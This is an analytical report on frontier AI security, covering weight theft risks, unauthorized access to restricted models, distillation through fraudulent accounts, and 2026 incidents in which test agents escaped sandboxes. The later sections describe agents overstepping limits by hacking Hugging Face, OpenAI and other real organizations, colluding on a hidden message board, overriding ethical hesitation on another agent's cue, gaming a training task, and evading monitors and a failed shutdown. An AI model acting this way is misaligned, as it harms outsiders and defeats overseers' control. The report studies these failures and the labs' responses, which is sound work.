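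The remaining dispute is whether the labs are at level 3 or slightly below it. The difference matters a good deal for the breach reading, because a level 3 lab should be able to stop crime syndicates and disloyal employees, while a lab below that level might lose its weights to people who would sell them. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders suggests a possible gap even at level 3, since RAND counts insiders among the attackers that a level 3 lab should stop. The size of the gap depends on which insiders Anthropic considers sophisticated.

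Some past gaps were more basic. The AI safety organization FAR.AI hosted *Security*, an undated talk on data centers, in which the speaker said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their laptops and that labs would probably scale this back. A lab that allows this practice does not meet level 2.

OpenAI has said less about which attackers it can stop. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that it had tested its safeguards and security controls more intensively because the model was so good at hacking. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company admits that its models got past isolation controls during tests and into parts of its research infrastructure. A skilled human starting from the same machines might have got as far. The company now wants governments to require developers to secure their systems.

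The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, recommended roughly level 2 security for models that could give serious help to biological or cyber attackers, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. These are recommendations for developers, so they don't show how well Google guards Gemini today.

In Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen says the labs should isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly, and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

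Both companies have been hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spies, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026) reports that they have also restricted access to their cryptography research and moved a security upgrade forward to 2027, from several years out. The upgrade, to encryption that future code-breaking machines should not be able to crack, is worth having, but it would not stop an employee who has permission to read the weights.

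### What a thief would gain

Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An estimate RAND used in 2024 put the cost of running a trained model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

The thief still needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. This is a small amount of information that many engineers know, and the thief might be able to work it out from the weights. Hardware is the bigger obstacle. An eight-chip AI server of the kind cloud companies rent out has roughly one to two terabytes of fast memory, so running a leading model may take several servers. Most hobbyists could not afford that for long, but a government or a well-funded gang could.

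A stolen copy runs without the lab's filters and monitoring, so tests with the safeguards off are a better guide to what a thief could do than to what a subscriber could do.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes such a test. The institute, a government body, had OpenAI's models attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. It had planted weaknesses for a model to find in its earlier practice networks, but did not plant any in this one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that building and securing the network took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

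GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had broken into Hugging Face in July, failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

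The institute's test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) warns that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. A thief would be in a stronger position than that user, but the victim's security staff might still notice an intruder who needs 15 hours. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by urging organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

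Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a second set of tests, which used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, which Irregular calls Elite.

The gap between these models also means a stolen copy would soon be outdated. Someone who took GPT-5.6 Sol in July would have a model that fails a test its successor passed every time in November. To keep up, a thief would have to steal again or maintain hidden access, which states are better at than gangs.

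Some of a lab's most valuable assets can be stolen without special hardware. On December 2 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A method for breaking a code could fit in a short document, so a lab could secure its weights perfectly and still lose such a discovery.

Models that hack this well also make the security levels less reliable. RAND's ratings of what each kind of attacker can do date from 2024, and it warned then that they might change. A gang with a strong hacking model may now manage attacks that once required a government. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that in September 2026, participants in a bug-hunting program used Anthropic's model to get into OpenAI's product. They were looking for flaws to fix, but criminals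 could try the same thing. A lab that meets level 3 as RAND described it in 2024 may no longer keep out the criminals that level 3 should stop.

### If a state can steal the weights, why not publish them?

The argument for publishing weights has three premises: that somebody will steal them, that the thief will do about as much harm with them as the whole world would if they were public, and that secrecy mostly hurts defenders. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter relied on a version of this argument.

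If a foreign government is certain to steal the model, it will do the same harm whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The developer then has to compare only the harm and the good that everyone else would do with published weights.

If the theft is likely but not certain, publishing also hands the model to a government that might have failed to get it. The net cost of publishing is then roughly

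H + (1 − p) × S − B

where H is the harm by everyone other than the state, S is the harm the state would do, p is the chance that the state steals the weights anyway, and B is the benefit of openness. As p rises toward 1, the middle term shrinks to nothing, but H stays where it was.

The argument is therefore a serious objection to keeping a model closed only to keep it from the Chinese government, but not to keeping it closed because of fraudsters and extortionists. It also assumes that the thief would keep the model private, which might not happen.

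| What happens to the weights | Who can use them | Hardware | Delay | What defenders can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state keeps a secret copy | One government and its helpers | Several servers, many more for large campaigns | Everyone else waits for an open model of equal strength | The lab's hosted model, with its refusals |
| A criminal group sells access | Customers who can find and pay the seller | The seller's servers | Time to set up a service and find buyers | The same hosted model |
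| Someone dumps them in public | Anyone with enough hardware | Several servers, or fewer after compression | Days | The hosted model, and the leaked files if their lawyers agree |
| The developer publishes them | Anyone | Their own, or a commercial host's | Almost none | The files, with permission to use them |

It is plausible that somebody will steal the weights, and a state that keeps a secret copy could do terrible damage with it, for instance by spying on other governments or sabotaging power grids. Publishing the weights would still lead to more misuse than such a theft, because it would add attacks by every gang that can rent a server to those by the state.

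Keeping a model's weights secret also gives defenders time that they would lose if the developer published the weights. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months in hacking ability. It has since measured smaller gaps, but cautions that future open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps in ability. Even a few months are useful, because defenders can use the stronger models to find and fix flaws before most attackers have anything similar, a period OpenAI calls a "defender's window".

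The best reply on behalf of the theft argument is that a secret copy may not stay secret. The National Security Agency lost a collection of its own hacking tools, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put them online in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used one of those tools to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The agency had reportedly used the underlying flaw for years, but the worldwide damage came only after the tools were published. Microsoft had also issued a fix in March, which protected everyone who had installed it.

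A criminal group would probably rent out access to a stolen model rather than sell the file, because a buyer could resell it. Such a service, with no safeguards, could give many more fraudsters access to the model than a state would, and it might do more everyday harm. But unlike a free download, it would depend on advertising, payments and running servers, all of which the police can target. The premise that a theft is bound to happen is also weaker for criminals, because a lab that really is at level 3 should keep most of them out.

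An anonymous public dump comes closest to an open release. Copies of smaller leaked models spread within days, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public. The premise that a thief would cause as much misuse as the public nearly holds here, because the public has the weights too. Whether a dump will happen is less certain. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing the Meta and Mistral cases. But both companies had given copies to outsiders, and the states best able to steal a closely held model would lose their advantage by publishing it. An angry employee or an activist might publish the weights, but a lab at level 3 should be able to stop most such people.

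A dump of stolen weights would also serve defenders worse than a proper release of the same model. A hospital's lawyers would be unlikely to let its security team run stolen weights, and reputable cloud companies would refuse to host them, but criminals would use them anyway. If a leading model leaked this way, its developer would have a good reason to license the leaked version quickly so that defenders could use it too. That reason applies only after a dump, when attackers already have the weights.

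## How have outsiders used restricted models without stealing them?

Someone who gets into a closed model through another person's account doesn't get the weights, so the lab can lock them out once it notices. Outsiders have got in by guessing a web address, buying stolen account keys and opening thousands of false accounts. The false accounts probably matter most for the debate over open models, because Chinese companies have allegedly used them to train models whose weights they then published.

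### A model for invited users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not sell it to the public. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's reason, which was that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic still published a 244-page description of the model, which it had never done before for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

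Anthropic offered the model through the Project Glasswing program, which let organizations that build or run important software look for flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and more than 40 other organizations also got access. They could use the model through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Organizations of this size have many employees and contractors, so many people worked for organizations with access to a model that was officially restricted.

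Automated systems monitored these users for misuse but did not block their requests, according to *Project Glasswing*, hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's documentation. Leaving requests unblocked makes sense for security staff, who often have to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. But it meant that Anthropic relied mainly on not giving access to the wrong people.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations and required each to meet its security standards first. It also warned that many other companies would probably have similar models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards.

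In the same announcement, on June 2, Anthropic called building strong enough safeguards a major challenge, and wrote that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had safeguards good enough to offer such a model to everyone. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking, and that Anthropic lifted some of them in Mythos 5, which it kept for a small group.

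### How strangers got into Mythos

Almost everything known about the unauthorized use of Mythos comes from a Bloomberg report of April 21, 2026, which other outlets repeated. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* adds that a member of the group that used the model gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group therefore very likely had access, but much of the rest of the account comes from the group itself.

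In that story, hackers called TeamPCP first compromised LiteLLM, a free program that developers use to send requests to many companies' AI models. A second group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to get into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the data included personal information about Mercor's recruits, and that Meta paused its contracts with the company.

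The people who got into Mythos were apparently a third group. They used details from the Mercor leak about how Anthropic named and stored earlier models to guess where it had put the new one. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had permission to use some of Anthropic's systems.

The group learned where to look from data leaked in the Mercor breach, but got in through the contractor's access, so Tom's Hardware goes too far in concluding that the Mercor breach caused the one at Anthropic. LiteLLM is open-source software, not an AI model, so its role here is not evidence about open weights.

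The group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model and still had access when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). Its members reportedly tried to avoid Anthropic's notice by asking Mythos for simple things, such as websites, which a monitor for hacking would not flag.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* also covers the inquiry, but no final result seems to be public. The details about the guessed address, the link to Mercor and the harmless use of the model therefore come from press reports, and the group had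 an obvious reason to describe itself as harmless.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, states that with one exception, no misuse case involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This fits the group's account. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices, and these users went unblocked for two weeks.

### Stolen keys

Criminals can also use a closed model with a stolen API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show whose account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense. Developers sometimes publish code that contains their keys.

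The best-documented case involves a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024 Microsoft found that someone was using its customers' keys to make illicit content with the Azure OpenAI Service, which provides paid access to OpenAI's models. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December. Microsoft later named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Information Security Buzz.

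According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members of the network wrote tools for getting around the safeguards, others sold access to the tools, and customers made the images. Microsoft says the sellers included instructions for producing sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

Unlike the Mythos case, this one involves real misuse after unauthorized access, so it is better evidence for the breach reading. But the keys leaked from customers, so nobody had to break into OpenAI or Microsoft. The network also had to defeat the models' safeguards, which a paying customer might have managed too. People could already make sexual images of celebrities with open image models such as Stable Diffusion, so the buyers did not depend on stolen keys, though they may have wanted better pictures or less trouble.

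No criminal case from 2026 seems to be as well documented, but reselling access has become a large business. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. These accounts were mostly fake rather than stolen, but they weaken the hosted service in a similar way, because Anthropic's logs show the reseller's account and not the person who wrote the request.

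### Distillation through false accounts

Some of the resellers' biggest customers are AI companies. A company that wants to distill Claude writes many questions, sends them to Claude, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

Training a model on a restricted model's answers doesn't always require many of them. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, described in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (AsiaOne, 2026).

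In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them to distill Claude on a far larger scale. In a June letter to two US senators, it accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Abilities it tried to copy |
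|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Software engineering, working through long tasks |

Each account in Alibaba's campaign, which ran from April 22 to June 5, averaged about 26 exchanges a day, a rate an ordinary programmer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or thousands of variations on the same prompt.

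Anthropic also says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gave DeepSeek worked solutions to train on, and had Claude grade answers so that DeepSeek's own model could learn from the scores. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence and traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. Outsiders can't check most of this, because the logs belong to Anthropic. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Lawfare noted that OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks that February, and Google described one with 100,000 queries to Gemini.

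The US government supported the accusations. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about foreign distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a more detailed advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also wrote that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. By mid-2026 Z.AI had taken billions of tokens, or word fragments, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according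 to CyberInsider's summary of the advisory.

Some details in the advisory are odd. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or got the dates wrong. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's targets, although OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to use. These problems are a reason to be cautious about the list, though they don't refute the main accusation.

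The day after the advisory, China's Foreign Ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", and its spokesperson attributed the country's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were also open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

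The officials were right about distillation itself. American labs use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and it is not inherently illegal. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors and artists over their own training data. But this defense does not cover the false accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so these companies were breaking its rules whatever they did with the answers.

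### How much did distillation narrow the gap?

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, even though the United States has far more computing power. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too.

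Several writers on AI also think Washington overrates distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from a leading model give a new one a good start in reasoning, but argues that Chinese labs would not slow down much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt small independent labs more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. AI researcher Nathan Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today* that labs can now use strong open-weight models as teachers, so they have less need for Claude or GPT.

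Anthropic's own figures partly support the skeptics. MiniMax had almost 90 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet TechInformed reports that both companies had models in the top 15 on a leading performance ranking. If that performance depended mainly on Claude's answers, DeepSeek should have struggled with so few. But DeepSeek may also have learned from other models or used accounts that Anthropic never found, and a small number of well-chosen answers can improve a model more than millions of routine ones.

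A lab could settle much of the question by training the same model twice, once with Claude's answers and once without. None of the accused companies seems to have published such a test. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the American disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. Anthropic has a stake in the answer because it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. On this evidence, distillation probably saved Chinese labs time and money, but it has not been shown to be the main cause of their progress.

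### From closed services to open weights

Several of the accused companies have published their models' weights, including Z.AI with GLM models such as GLM-5.3 and Moonshot with Kimi K2. If such a company trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them gets some of Claude's abilities without an Anthropic account.

A model distilled from Anthropic's runs without Anthropic's filters and account bans, which work only on its own servers. Anthropic's training against harmful requests may not carry over either, because a company that wants a better programming model will collect working code and discard refusals. Anthropic predicts that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards, and that publishing their weights multiplies the danger. The prediction is plausible, but Anthropic gives no measurements to support it. Developers can also add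 their own safeguards, as Z.AI evidently did with GLM 5.2, since hackers were soon discussing how to remove them.

A distiller may be able to copy some of a model's hacking skill even if the model refuses to answer questions about hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos's ability to find flaws to its general skill at understanding and changing complex software. Three of the four campaigns in the table targeted programming or tool use, and a model that learns to program well from Claude may also become better at hacking.

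Distilled abilities can also reach a government directly, without an open release. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained defense systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026).

Western companies learn from the Chinese models in turn. The American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Kimi learned from Claude, some of Claude's ability may have passed into Inkling, though no one could say how much. Thinking Machines did nothing wrong in using the data.

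The claim that closed labs cause more misuse than open releases therefore compares two sources that are not independent. Suppose the police trace 100 frauds to AI models, 60 to closed models and 40 to open-weight ones. Suppose also that 10 of those 40 would have failed without abilities that the open model learned from Claude through false accounts. Closed services then contributed to 70 frauds and open releases to 40, which adds up to 110 because ten frauds needed both. Anthropic might have prevented those ten by catching the false accounts, as might the open model's developer by keeping its weights private.

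## What happened when labs' own models broke out of their tests?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and spent three days breaking into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's own staff were running the test, and nobody had stolen the models or used a false account to access them. OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it began. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed smaller cases.

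### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the test's 898 tasks, a model has to exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block hacking requests on its public service. The models ran as agents, able to use programs and take many steps without a person directing them. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. The agents could install software from a shared store on OpenAI's network, but they had no direct internet access.

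Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of them. Agents that were stuck began leaving one another messages in the software store, then used a flaw in it to reach the internet.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

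In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, but METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the automated scorer. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board, but their written reasoning assumed that the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

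Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that run Hugging Face's live service. They took full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for other systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which total about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions, which was also the day the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's timeline. Nearly 5,000 of the actions came before that day, when the agents were escaping, searching for passwords and breaking into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

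The damage could have been much worse. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The agents changed one private code repository, but the change never reached a live product. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside investigators and work around hosted models that refused to analyze the attack logs.

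The agents also attacked OpenAI, and by July 19 they had administrator control of part of its research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some agents that called the attack unethical in their reasoning and left the board. Another agent stopped because the attack looked unauthorized, then resumed when a different agent posted the word "GO". The models' safety training evidently had some effect, but a message from another agent could override it.

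### Warnings from May onward

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team sees this and the message board |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the software store |
| June 27 | A security alarm goes off; on-call staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
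| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents crashes the store; OpenAI finds the takeover and shuts the store down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes hacking tests with a rebuilt store |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates a new alarm and connects its models to the attack |
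| July 21 | OpenAI publicly admits its part |

OpenAI could have stopped this in late May, on June 27 or on July 5. It came closest in July, when staff removed the shared password and blocked the flaw that the agents had used to take over the store. That would have been a reasonable response to an ordinary software fault. But the managers in charge did not know how much the agents had been working together, although another team had seen the message board weeks earlier. The agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed.

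OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate after it knew what to look for, but the estimate is easy to believe because the agents were often very explicit about what they were doing.

Training had probably made the problem worse. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run for the main model behind the attack, an internal research model it never planned to release.

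Most of this history comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) points out that the company asked the outside researchers to look only at July 7 to July 13. METR says its scope began on June 26, but that nearly everything it read dated from July 7 or later. No independent group has published a review of the May warnings or of OpenAI's decision to keep testing. OpenAI's account is credible because it embarrasses the company, but it may be incomplete.

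### Anthropic, Meta and a shared vendor

After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

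All three cases happened during tests with Irregular, an outside company that builds hacking exercises. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of live data. In each run its reasoning eventually recognized that the system was real, but it kept going.
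- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the credentials it collected there to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when its reasoning concluded that the target was real.

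Anthropic argues that these were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, since Claude had false information and did not break out of anything. That is a fair description of the third case, but it is much less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that its target was real. Anthropic itself wrote that Mythos 5 had gone further than it should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

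ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later found their incidents had gone further than they first said. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organization's incident database, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted training.

Meta has also said that one of its models hacked real systems during testing before release. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and British government researchers among those that have disclosed such cases. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at all three companies involved the same outside tester, Irregular.

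The attack on Hugging Face started on OpenAI's own machines, so the shared vendor does not explain it. According to Digital Trends, a separate OpenAI case, which the company disclosed on August 4, began with a mistake at Irregular. Still, one contractor's error can affect several labs at once, and a lab that secures its own sandboxes may also depend on a contractor's.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the British researchers, who were at the AI Security Institute, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access but had not told them to target real people or organizations. A government body ran this test, so the problem is not confined to companies that sell closed models.

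The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) classifies the OpenAI, Anthropic and British cases as losses of control, because nobody had authorized what the models did. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Both descriptions fit, since better sandboxes would have prevented most of the harm, but the labs needed them because the models would attack whatever they could reach.

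### What "tens of thousands of incidents" means

On September 26, Axios published a much larger number. Citing anonymous sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and that the total could grow.

An incident in this count is any case in which a model took a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox, hijacking a website, creating a message board, writing prompts for itself or trying to get around a monitor. The count includes failed attempts, tests in which the companies were trying to make a model misbehave, and some events outside testing. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

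A count this broad gets large quickly because the companies run at least hundreds of thousands of tests. If reviewers flagged something in 5% of 400,000 runs, they would have 20,000 incidents even if no model had left its sandbox. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, but Anthropic had designed those tasks to be solvable only by escaping. By contrast, Anthropic's July review found real break-ins in about one run in 23,500.

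The Axios figure is a useful guide to how often these models try things they shouldn't in laboratory tests, but it is little help in estimating how many people they have harmed. It therefore isn't comparable to a count of crimes such as frauds or company hacks.

Some of the incidents affected outsiders. Mills lists 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents leaked online, a breach of an Australian government website and attempts to hack other sites. Independent researchers had found more traces of the agents' activity earlier that month. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another with tasks. They also accessed a page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times. The users whose images leaked have a more serious complaint than the teacher, who had some edits to clean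 up. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe case OpenAI had seen.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all use of the research model behind the attack and locked away its weights. In August it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26.

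The company adopted new containment rules during this period. Risky code must run in stronger sandboxes behind two independent layers of network controls, with no direct or indirect route to the internet. Monitors must read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or tests. When a monitor raises one of the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

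These rules soon failed. On September 20, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

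This escape was much milder than July's, and OpenAI caught it in minutes instead of days. But noticing an escape is of limited use if the agent then has hours to act. In July, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of machines.

OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) describes the upgrades after the July attack as insufficient. The company resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, in environments cut off from the live internet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Blocking internet access is a simpler safeguard than filtering it because it does not depend on finding every gap in the filter, but it makes it harder to train models for work that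 needs the web.

### Do the escapes support the claim?

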